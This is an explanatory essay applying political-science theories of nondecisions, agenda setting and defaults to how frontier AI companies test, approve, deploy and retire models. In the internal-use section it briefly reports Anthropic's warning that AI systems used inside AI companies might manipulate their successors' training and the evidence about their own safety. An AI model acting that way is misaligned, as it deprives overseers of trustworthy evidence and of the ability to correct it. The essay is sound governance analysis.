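# Nondecision-making and agenda control in frontier AI deployment

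## What a nondecision is, and how an AI model comes to be released

Nondecision-making is a political science term for the ways values, rules and power keep a concern from becoming a question that someone must decide. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz of Bryn Mawr College developed the concept in the early 1960s, during an argument over who held power in American towns. Scholars have seldom applied it to AI companies, but it suits them because many people handle a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) between its training and retirement, and at several points the model can move to the next stage without anyone having to make a decision.

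In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company finishes training a model in March and plans to sell it in June. Company policy requires a safety review before any public launch. In the first week, engineers start using the model to write code and give it access to the company's own systems. One of them wonders whether an untested model should have that access. But the only scheduled review meeting concerns the June launch, and her colleagues are glad of the help, so she does not pursue the question. By June, engineers have used the model inside the company for three months without anyone approving or refusing this use.

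Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

### Counting decisions in New Haven

The concept came out of a dispute over how to study power. In the 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter tried to find out who ran Atlanta by asking people who knew the city. According to *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* (2005), a panel of fourteen picked the top ten leaders from each of four lists, and Hunter then interviewed leaders from the resulting group of forty. He concluded that a closed circle, mostly corporate executives, settled many important issues in private and left committees of lesser figures to carry out the policies. Critics such as the political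 scientist Nelson Polsby replied that Hunter had measured reputations for power, which cannot establish who influenced a particular decision.

Robert Dahl studied decisions instead. For *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut, he traced who successfully initiated and who successfully vetoed proposals in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, then compared the names across the three areas. New Haven was a good place to look for rule by the wealthy, since in 1957 the fifty largest property owners held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. Dahl called the system pluralist. He found that only a few people had much direct influence, but they were mostly different people in different areas, and none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study hinted at a secret cabal of the wealthy.

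Bachrach and Baratz answered in 1962 with "Two Faces of Power". They accepted the criticism of Hunter but argued that Dahl's method also fixed its conclusions in advance. A researcher who counts wins and losses over proposals misses the power of a group that can stop a matter from being proposed at all. This was the second face of power. According to Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the article became the most cited that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

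Baldwin thinks later readers have been unfair to Dahl. The 1962 article criticized only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. It did not challenge Dahl's general definition of 1957, which measures one person's power over another by how far the first can make the second act differently. That definition covers keeping a subject off the agenda. Dahl had also written in *Who Governs?* that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them. His idea of power was therefore not crude, but counting initiatives and vetoes still leaves out proposals that nobody made.

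### The 1963 definition

A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations among groups or the instruments of force, singly or in combination, "prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues which call for decisions". A grievance at that early stage is a latent issue, meaning a concern that someone holds but that has not yet come up for decision.

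Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a small town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held the leading posts. Bachrach and Baratz granted that the administrators had made a decision to keep quiet. But nobody else had decided anything about the schools' complaints, which never reached the town's leaders.

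Bachrach and Baratz distinguish nondecisions from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide", both of which are choices. A school board that votes down a new building has made a negative decision, and so has one that puts the matter off until next year. A chief executive who reads a worrying test report also makes a decision whether she postpones the launch or goes ahead, though going ahead may be a terrible one. A nondecision occurs only if the worry never comes up for decision by her or anyone else with the authority to act on it.

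An organisation's ordinary workings often hold such a worry back. Bachrach and Baratz called this the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, meaning the values and procedures that let some issues in and keep others out. Schattschneider held that organization itself "is the mobilization of bias", a line that SMU's university course sheet *Schattschneider Reading Questions* includes for discussion. Springdale's unanimity rule illustrates his point. The rule formally favoured no subject over any other, but it gave anyone who expected a single dissenter a reason not to speak.

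The 1963 paper is ambiguous about whether somebody must intend a nondecision. Near the start, Bachrach and Baratz describe nondecision-making as a practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by "manipulating" values and procedures, which sounds deliberate. In the Springdale passage, they allow that leaders may sustain the bias "indirectly and unconsciously". The version that doesn't require intent fits companies better, since whoever drafts an approval form may exclude a question without ever having thought of it. But without intent, almost anything that failed to happen could count as a nondecision. Two conditions limit the term. Somebody must have held the concern, and some identifiable value, rule or power relation must have kept it from becoming a question. Bachrach and Baratz believed that a researcher can observe both even though the nondecision itself is invisible, but their critics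 disputed this.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes treated winning an open conflict as the first dimension of power and control of the agenda as the second. He added a third, which is shaping what people want so that no grievance forms. For example, a researcher at an AI company might come to believe, along with everyone around her, that releasing models early is the safest course. She would have no doubts to suppress, and her agreement would look the same whether or not someone had cultivated it. The second edition (2005) made such power harder to diagnose because, as Baldwin recounts, it conceded that power can benefit the people subject to it, as in teaching or parenting, and that everyone's interests are multiple and conflicting. The researcher might favour early release because of her convictions, her salary and the company's culture together.

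### Accidents, oversights and secrets

Accidents and oversights can look like nondecisions. If an engineer sends customers the wrong version of a model by mistake, that is an accident, because no rule or value kept a question from being raised. Oversights resemble nondecisions more closely. If nobody had thought of the danger, there was no latent issue. If a rule required a check and the person responsible forgot it, there was a procedure for raising the question, but it wasn't followed. Cases between an oversight and a nondecision are harder to classify. In these, people failed to think of a danger because they had learned from using a checklist to look elsewhere, and records seldom show whether this happened.

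A decision made in secret is still a decision, as in the case of New Haven's renewal plan. According to *Contentious Urban Redevelopment*, the mayor, the development administrator and the director of the redevelopment authority drew up the plan "in secrecy" and tried it out on the business community before creating citizen committees to work on it. Residents had no part in drafting the alternatives. The three officials knew what they were choosing, and they were exercising agenda control, the power to settle which questions come up, in what order and against which alternatives. A secret decision and a nondecision look the same to an outsider, who sees an outcome with no public record of a choice. Telling them apart usually takes internal documents or testimony, and AI companies release few of either.

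### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what the companies publish is of two kinds. One is the safety framework, a developer's policy linking the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the central promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy is voluntary, but GovAI notes that such frameworks have since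 served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A framework matters here because it obliges people to answer certain questions. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". It also found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no procedure connecting the breach of a risk threshold to a decision about deployment. At such a company, nobody may be obliged to act on an alarming test result.

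A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having High capability, a formal category in its framework, in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Developers generally publish a card at launch, so it describes a choice they have already made. It is good evidence of what a company tested but weaker evidence of what the company ignored, because the company may have decided a missing subject in a private meeting or never discussed it.

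### From training to retirement

The steps below vary from company to company. OpenAI has set them out in unusual detail in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Neither document lists what happens by default if nobody decides (the "reversion point" in formal models of agendas), so the defaults given here are inferences from how each step works.

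**Training.** Executives and research leads usually make the decision to start a large training run, because it ties up so much computing power. Once started, the run continues until it finishes or someone stops it. OpenAI commits to reviewing a model at some checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that a severe risk could arise before external release, so the review depends on someone having made the forecast.

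**Internal use.** The decision to use a model internally often falls to research and engineering teams, and if nobody considers it, use begins and spreads. Whether a review applies depends largely on its trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, but it covers purely internal agents if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". In the later document, OpenAI extends its risk process to internal use "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. One reason to go further is Anthropic's warning that AI systems widely used inside AI companies might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety.

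**Safety tests.** Safety staff run the tests. At OpenAI, the results go to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership. The group can determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper study. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Staffing can change. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of the split. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders on each risk report to the head of safety.

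If nobody adds a test for a danger, the danger goes unmeasured and the launch proceeds. OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm that is hard to measure is unlikely to qualify, so the criteria can be read as a mobilization of bias, whatever their merits as a way to concentrate effort. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies. That was an explicit decision, recorded in a public change log, but it could lead to a nondecision on each later model, because staff reviewing a launch under the framework no longer had to ask about persuasion. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a risk category in the legal-compliance document, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. A pre-release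 result on manipulation is therefore unlikely to stop a release by itself.

**Sign-off** is the clearest decision point in the sequence, meaning a step at which a named person or body must choose before work can continue. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate makes the go/no-go decision, and the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice. The board may reverse a decision afterwards. A covered model should stay unreleased unless it is approved, so the default is cautious, but a product change outside the framework needs no such sign-off and follows the ordinary launch process.

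The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the group. It also reports that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Anthropic took a smaller step in April 2026, when it began letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust can use this power to raise questions, but not to stop a release.

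Executives may first limit access to a model by offering it only to selected customers or under special restrictions. Governments can also intervene. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. If nobody revisits the terms of access, an arrangement that everyone thought was temporary can last.

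A model's general release requires someone to switch it on for the public, so it shouldn't happen without a decision. But once executives have set a launch date, teams work towards it, and in practice a person with doubts has to act to stop the release.

Product teams usually decide on later updates to a model. OpenAI calls for a fresh review when new conditions of use make its existing reports no longer reasonably applicable, or when an incremental update brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under the second trigger, someone must notice the increase before the framework requires the tests that would measure it. OpenAI adds that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which leaves staff free not to. If nobody raises the matter, the update ships based on the old review.

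Companies tend to retire models because of cost and product planning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not require anyone to decide whether an old model should stay in service. It commits the company to considering every six months whether to update its risk reports, but only for its "most capable frontier models". A model that newer ones have surpassed can drop out of that check while customers are still using it.

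## A flying club and Oregon school budgets: how agendas and defaults decide outcomes

Whoever controls an agenda can keep questions off it and can also influence how a group answers the questions that remain. In the 1970s economists and political scientists worked out how far this influence goes by studying clubs, legislatures and school budgets. Much of what they found applies to any group that votes on proposals somebody else has written, including a committee that reviews AI models.

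### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. As they recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club was to choose among them by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott reported in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) that they had designed the meeting's agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and that the club voted for that fleet.

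Nobody can vote separately on hundreds of fleets, so the agenda divided the choice into a series of questions. Each question split the remaining fleets into two sets, and the majority eliminated one. Suppose the first question is whether to own six planes or seven. A member who loves one particular seven-plane fleet but dislikes all the others has to guess which seven-plane fleet would survive the later votes. Plott and Levine assumed that some members vote for the set that contains their favourite, some vote against the set that contains their worst option, and some compare the average appeal of the two sets. An agenda designer who knows the members' preferences, and roughly how many follow each rule, can forecast every vote and arrange the questions to favour the fleet the designer wants.

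The club might have picked the same fleet under a different agenda, so Plott and Levine tested the agenda's effect in laboratory experiments. They paid volunteers according to the option their group chose, which fixed each person's preferences and let the experimenters vary only the agenda. The agenda changed what the groups chose, and Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They did not know how widely the result held. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), acknowledged that the experiments had severely restricted conversation among committee members. Colleagues in a company can talk before a meeting and agree on a plan, which probably makes them harder to steer than the volunteers were.

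### Majorities that go round in circles

Control of the agenda matters most when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three reviewers must choose between a full launch, a limited launch and a delay. Ana ranks the options in that order. Ben wants a limited launch, then a delay, then a full launch. Cara wants a delay but would take a full launch over a limited one, because she thinks a limited launch would carry most of the same risk and attract little scrutiny. By two votes to one, a full launch beats a limited launch, a limited launch beats a delay, and a delay beats a full launch. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, she can get whichever outcome she likes by saving it for the last vote.

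The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles of this kind can take in every possible policy. His theorem concerns policies that vary along at least two dimensions, such as the length of testing and the number of customers at launch. Members vote for whichever of two policies is closer to their own ideal. The online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* states that the theorem applies only when there is no equilibrium, meaning that every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. Then a chair who knows everyone's preferences can lead the committee from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

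The result does not depend much on the assumption about distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two members' preferences coincide locally. He added that a suitable agenda can even reach "Pareto dominated points", which are outcomes that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

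These theorems show what a chair could do with unlimited votes and a patient committee, but most chairs have neither. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end somewhere in the middle. The cycles also disappear when one option, the Condorcet winner, would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) summarise research in which this option wins whatever the agenda, under conditions that arise fairly naturally in politics.

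Suppose a committee has to settle a single number, such as how many weeks to test a model, and each member prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. The median member's ideal then beats every alternative, so the chair gains nothing by controlling the order of votes. She can still get her way if only she can make proposals.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this power. Their "setter" is typically a school superintendent who wants as large a budget as possible and alone decides what to put to the voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a rule outside the setter's control determines what happens, and this fallback has a large effect in the model on the budget the setter can get. In one of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a bridge to replace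 an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade them to spend, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

The mathematics is simple if preferences are symmetric, so that each member prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. Let *m* be the median member's ideal, *q* the default and *x* the proposal. The median member accepts *x* if it is at least as close to her ideal as the default is:

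|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

The proposals that satisfy this lie between *q* and its mirror image on the other side of *m*, which is 2*m* − *q*. A majority votes as she does. In a choice between two points on a line, everyone on one side of the midpoint prefers one of them and everyone on the other side prefers the other, and the median member's side is always the larger. The setter therefore works out the range between *q* and 2*m* − *q* and proposes the point in it that she likes best. (As Romer and Rosenthal do, the model assumes that a member who is indifferent votes yes.)

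Now suppose that the median member of a review committee wants 8 weeks of testing and the person who writes the proposals wants 2.

| Default | Proposals the committee would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 to 14 weeks | 2 weeks, with no vote |
| 10 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 20 weeks | anything up to 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Any, if members may amend freely | not applicable | 8 weeks |

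With a default of 2 weeks, the proposer already has what she wants and no reason to propose anything. Most of the committee would like more testing, but this remains a latent issue because the rules let nobody else raise it. In this model, the default and the proposer's monopoly on proposals together produce a nondecision.

A default of 10 weeks does better. The median reviewer wants 8 weeks, so she finds 6 exactly as good as 10, and 6 is the shortest period she will accept. A default of 20 weeks protects her less. It is 12 weeks more than she wants, while 2 weeks is only 6 fewer, so she votes for 2. As the default rises from 8 weeks to 14, each extra week shortens the testing she gets by a week, and beyond 14 the proposer gets the 2 weeks he wants.

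A strict default alone doesn't remove the proposer's power, because she can use it as a threat. If a model must stay unreleased until a committee approves it, the default is in effect unlimited weeks of testing. Reviewers who think never releasing the model would be a serious loss may then approve a testing plan they consider much too short. The rule still helps because it forces a vote and lets reviewers refuse if they prefer no release to a hasty one. But to get 8 weeks, the committee needs either a default close to 8 or the right to amend the proposal.

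Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson about a plan in the US Congress to review every federal programme from a base of zero at least once every five years. Its supporters hoped to get rid of wasteful programmes. Romer and Rosenthal argued that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies that wrote the proposals when most legislators wanted to keep a programme. They thought a default above zero would limit spending better as long as the agencies controlled the agenda.

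### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model. A school district could raise local taxes up to a set amount without voters' approval. This default was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons no current superintendent could affect. In many districts it was zero. If school officials had to offer what the median voter wanted, the default would make no difference to spending, but if they could make take-it-or-leave-it offers, districts with low defaults should spend more.

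*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed budget votes for the 1971–72 school year in 111 districts. It found that the default mattered most around a threshold of about $211 per student, which the researchers interpreted as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts with defaults just below the threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts with defaults just above it. The threat of closure was real, because schools in some districts had closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

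The rest of the evidence fits the simple model less well. Above the threshold, higher defaults went with somewhat higher proposals. The model predicts the opposite when the setter knows exactly how people will vote, though a version with uncertain turnout allows either result. The evidence therefore most strongly supports one part of the theory, that a setter gains when refusal would be a disaster.

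Voters also misjudged what would happen if they rejected the budget. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student whether or not the budget passed, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that people voted as though this money did not exist. If voters had known about it, they would have seen that the default budget was above the threshold in nearly every district. Officials could therefore benefit from a threat that was partly imaginary. A proposer at an AI company might have a similar advantage if only she can tell reviewers what the consequences of a delay would be, though nobody has measured this.

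Districts could try again after a defeat. Sixty-nine of them passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2%, although the theory suggested that officials would start high and come down. Sixteen put the same budget to the voters again and 3 asked for slightly more. Resubmitting much the same budget seems to have worked about as well as cutting it. Ladha and colleagues suspected that a first defeat alarmed parents into voting in larger numbers, and that some opponents changed their minds as school closure came nearer.

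Oregon later changed the default itself. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year if voters rejected a budget. Officials still wrote the proposals, but voters had less to fear from rejecting them. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. The result agrees with the model and is more convincing than a comparison between districts, which may differ in many ways besides their defaults.

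### What the setter model leaves out

The basic model has one vote and no uncertainty, and members can't bargain, form coalitions or hold out for a better offer. Lupia (1994) relaxed some of these assumptions in a model where the setter knows more than the voters and may have to pay to make a proposal. If the cost is too high, she proposes nothing and the default stands. In a company, raising a concern might take a week of paperwork or an argument with a senior colleague, and a concern worth raising in principle may not be worth that much trouble to any one person.

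Repeated proposals can make the setter even more powerful. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter who can keep making proposals and adapt each one to the result of the last vote. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters see what she is doing and she can't commit to later offers. The result requires a condition on preferences that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when policies are complex enough. The condition would fail for a committee that chose only a number of weeks, because once the committee reached 8, no majority would agree to change the number. A persistent proposer has much more scope to shape a release plan that also covers customers, prices and safeguards.

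The model also takes the default and the committee's veto as given. At an AI company, the executives who propose a launch may have written the rule about what happens without approval, and they may be able to overrule the reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, only makes recommendations. The 2*m* − *q* calculation doesn't apply to a group like that, because the chief executive can launch after 2 weeks even if the group wants 8.

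Another way to measure agenda control is to ask what a person can guarantee for herself whatever anyone else does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) does this for someone who takes advice from an AI system. Her power is the best result she can secure, for each goal she might have, against the worst advice the system could give. In the model, she follows the advice some fraction of the time. If the system can recommend anything she could have done herself, what she can guarantee shrinks or stays the same as that fraction grows. Oberman identifies this shrinkage with the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described. The match is loose, because the model has no committee and the person loses options through habit rather than a rule about who may propose. But the measure also applies to the testing example. By voting no, the median reviewer can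 guarantee only the default, which may be 2 weeks from her ideal or 12. With a right to amend, she can guarantee 8 weeks.

### Boxes that are already ticked

Defaults also affect people who face no threat and could easily choose something else. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company's retirement savings plan. Employees originally had to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled new hires automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among people hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it. Many of the new hires also kept the 3% rate and the cautious fund the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

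Few defaults have an effect that large, and the average is uncertain. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of changes to how choices are presented. It reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (corrected from 0.45), and changes to defaults were among the most effective. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) accounted for this, the average fell to 0.04, and the evidence on the group of methods that includes defaults was inconclusive. That average combines very different interventions, so it doesn't overturn the result at Madrian and Shea's company, but it is a reason not to assume that every default has a similar effect.

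Anthropic used a preset of this kind in August 2025, when it changed its terms for people with Free, Pro and Max accounts. It had not previously trained its models on their conversations by default. Now it asked them to accept new terms in a window with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch below it, already turned on, that allowed training on their chats and coding sessions. If a user left the switch on, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new and resumed conversations, and users could alter the setting later. Business customers and developers under Anthropic's commercial terms were exempt.

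There were two defaults here. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to respond, and after that they had to choose before they could go on using Claude, so not responding did not count as consent. But a user who clicked "Accept" without looking at the switch did consent. Anthropic had put the question to everyone, so this was not a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, even though some users will have answered without noticing the question.

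## Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago: how to show that a question was kept from decision

Oregon's voters left a record when they rejected a budget, and Anthropic's users left one when they clicked "Accept". A question that nobody raises leaves no such record, so anyone who claims that something kept it off the agenda needs other evidence. The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to collect such evidence for *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which studies why many American cities took so long to make air pollution a political issue.

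### Two steel cities in Indiana

Crenson looked most closely at two neighbours, Gary and East Chicago. Lukes (1974) reports in *Power* that the two cities had equally dirty air and similar populations, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, and no strong party organisation when it acted. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city and made it prosperous.

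Crenson thought U.S. Steel's reputation explained much of the delay, and that a "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to hold the issue back. For a long time nobody raised the subject because people expected the company to oppose them, which political scientists call the effect of anticipated reactions. Activists later pressed for an ordinance but got nowhere for several years. Gary finally took up the issue largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act, and even then the company influenced the ordinance "without taking any action on it".

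One activist remembered that company executives would nod sympathetically "and agree that air pollution was terrible, and pat you on the head", but never did anything one way or the other. He wished they had put up a fight, because then the activists might have accomplished something.

Only part of those thirteen years is clearly a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 sense. In the early years the matter didn't come up. Later, activists were publicly asking for an ordinance. If the city government had considered a proposal and rejected it, that would have been a negative decision. But if officials avoided the subject because they couldn't tell where U.S. Steel stood, the company's silence was still keeping the question from being decided.

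### Fifty-one cities

Gary differed from East Chicago in both its dominant employer and its party organisation, and either might explain why Gary was slower to act on air pollution. Because two cities weren't enough to isolate the cause, Crenson went on to compare 51, using interviews with their political leaders.

Crenson measured industry's power by its reputation, as Floyd Hunter did with leaders in Atlanta. The critics' objection to Hunter has less force here, because Crenson claimed that people's beliefs about a company held them back, whether or not those beliefs were true.

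Air pollution tended to get less attention as an issue in cities where industry had a reputation for power, and in cities where industry kept quiet about it. Strong party organisations generally held the issue back too. Clean air benefits everyone a little, so it gives a party few specific favours to hand out, while the costs fall heavily on a few firms with good reason to resist. Crenson also found that one issue could draw attention away from another. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air.

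Gary fits poorly with one of Crenson's findings. In cities where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party made air pollution more likely to become an issue, which Crenson attributed to parties wanting to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party, so by this pattern its party should have helped raise the issue.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Lukes notes that most of Crenson's correlations lay between 0.20 and 0.40 and that the highest was 0.61. A correlation of 0.30 means that one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Lukes admired Crenson's book but concluded that the data only weakly supported its "highly plausible hypotheses".

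Gary's delay could have other explanations. The political scientist Kenneth Newton objected in 1972 that Crenson's method drew attention to the motives of industrialists and politicians and away from impersonal causes, such as the possibility that some forms of city government might be bad at handling air pollution. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, used institutional legacies to explain why Ohio, a pioneer, fell far behind New Jersey after the Second World War. If something similar was true of Gary, its delay could still have been a nondecision, since procedures, as well as companies, can keep a question from being decided, but U.S. Steel would deserve less of the blame.

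### What would have happened otherwise

Lukes used Gary to show that a researcher can study power even where there is no open conflict. He argued that any claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. The researcher has to justify that counterfactual and then identify how A prevented it. In an open conflict, the counterfactual is already clear because the loser has said what he wanted, but where there is no open conflict, the evidence must be indirect.

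The counterfactual for Gary is that residents would have acted against the smoke if U.S. Steel had not been so powerful. Lukes thought this well supported, because people would rather not be poisoned and similar people in East Chicago had taken action. But he added the condition that cleaner air must not have meant more unemployment.

A steelworker in a one-company town who expected a smoke ordinance to cost him his job might have thought it over and put up with the smoke. If the mills really would have cut jobs, he was making a reasonable trade-off. If he believed it only because of the company's reputation, his silence is an example of the power Crenson described. What happened to steel jobs in East Chicago after 1949 would be the natural evidence on whether the ordinance threatened jobs.

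Showing that something was a nondecision requires a weaker counterfactual than the one Lukes needed. The question only has to be one that would otherwise have reached the city government. Officials might then have debated it and chosen to tolerate the smoke for the sake of jobs, which would have been a negative decision. Similarly, someone who alleges a nondecision at an AI company has to show that a concern would otherwise have reached a person able to act on it, but not that the company would have held back the model.

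### Endless things that did not happen

Nelson Polsby raised the basic objection to such research in 1963, in a passage that Lukes quotes. Every event has infinitely many alternatives, so a researcher has to say which ones matter. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in a community wanted and did not get. He thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting those outcomes if people had pursued them openly. He would not accept non-events that only outside observers considered important.

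This rule is sensible, but it misses people like the school administrators in Springdale, who kept quiet because they expected to lose.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, thought the gap was not worth trying to fill because the necessary data were hard or impossible to get, and even the obtainable data could not support sensible conclusions about who held power. He also complained that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, though Crenson's book came out the same year. He added that the supply of possible nondecisions is endless, so researchers can choose the ones that suit their politics. Suppose a theory predicts that tenants in bad housing will demand repairs if left to themselves, and they don't. Wolfinger saw no way to tell whether someone had exercised power over them or the theory was wrong.

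Lukes replied that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power doesn't prove that nobody did. That is true, but proving that someone exercised power still requires evidence of what held the tenants back.

By then Bachrach and Baratz had made their idea easier to attack. In *Power and Poverty* (1970) they redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that a decision-maker would then seem to commit a nondecision every time he won. In their research on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even a business association's warm support for racial integration, which they argued helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. A term this broad is not very useful. The 1963 definition avoids this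 criticism because it treats a choice against something as a decision.

Wolfinger also gave an example of anticipated reactions silencing people at the top. In Seattle, a researcher had used reputations to identify a power structure of big businessmen. Most of its leading members favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have weakened the unions, but they were afraid to say so publicly, and the measure failed. Silence therefore doesn't by itself show who is powerful, since a chief executive may keep quiet for fear of her staff, and an engineer for fear of the chief executive.

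### Covert control and general bias

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept of nondecisions mixed up covert control, where someone quietly keeps a matter from coming up, with a general mobilization of bias, which may work against the people in charge as well as for them.

If a manager at an AI company tells her staff to leave a worrying test result out of the memo for a launch meeting, she is exercising covert control. If the result is left out because the memo follows a template with no place for such results, that is bias, and the manager may suffer from it as much as anyone if the result would have saved her from a disastrous launch. In both cases there is a nondecision at the meeting, because the meeting never considers the result. But in the first case the manager has also made a hidden decision, and an account that omits it would understate her responsibility.

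Debnam conceded that inaction involves power if someone can show that it was intentional. Gary is hard to classify by this test. The executives who nodded at the activists may have been stalling or may not have cared much about air pollution, and the activists would have seen the same thing either way.

Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* that Debnam had contradicted himself. He had said that such acts could be observed through the ordinary analysis of decisions, but he had also called them nonevents, which nobody can observe. Their point about observation is fair, but it doesn't remove the need to separate covert control from bias.

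In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz held that if an observer finds no conflict, open or hidden, the presumption must be that people agree. They later suspected that this relied too much on the interests people were aware of having, and that Crenson and Lukes might be right to look further. Looking further is riskier for AI releases than for air pollution. An analyst can fairly safely say that people have an interest in breathing clean air even if none of them has complained, but well-informed people disagree about what interest the public has in the timing of an AI release. Polsby had warned against analysts settling such questions on the public's behalf.

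The critics still allow a more modest claim. A researcher can count concerns that people held but did not pursue, if some evidence of those concerns survives, and can then look for what stopped people from pursuing them. Comparison also helps. Wolfinger himself cited Andrew McFarland's suggestion that it might identify nonevents in a particular place, and Crenson had compared cities for much the same purpose.

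### Five questions for a suspected nondecision

The argument over Gary suggests five questions to ask about any suspected nondecision. Crenson and his critics wrote about city politics, so applying the questions to AI companies extrapolates from their work.

| Question | Answer in Gary | Evidence against a nondecision |
|---|---|---|
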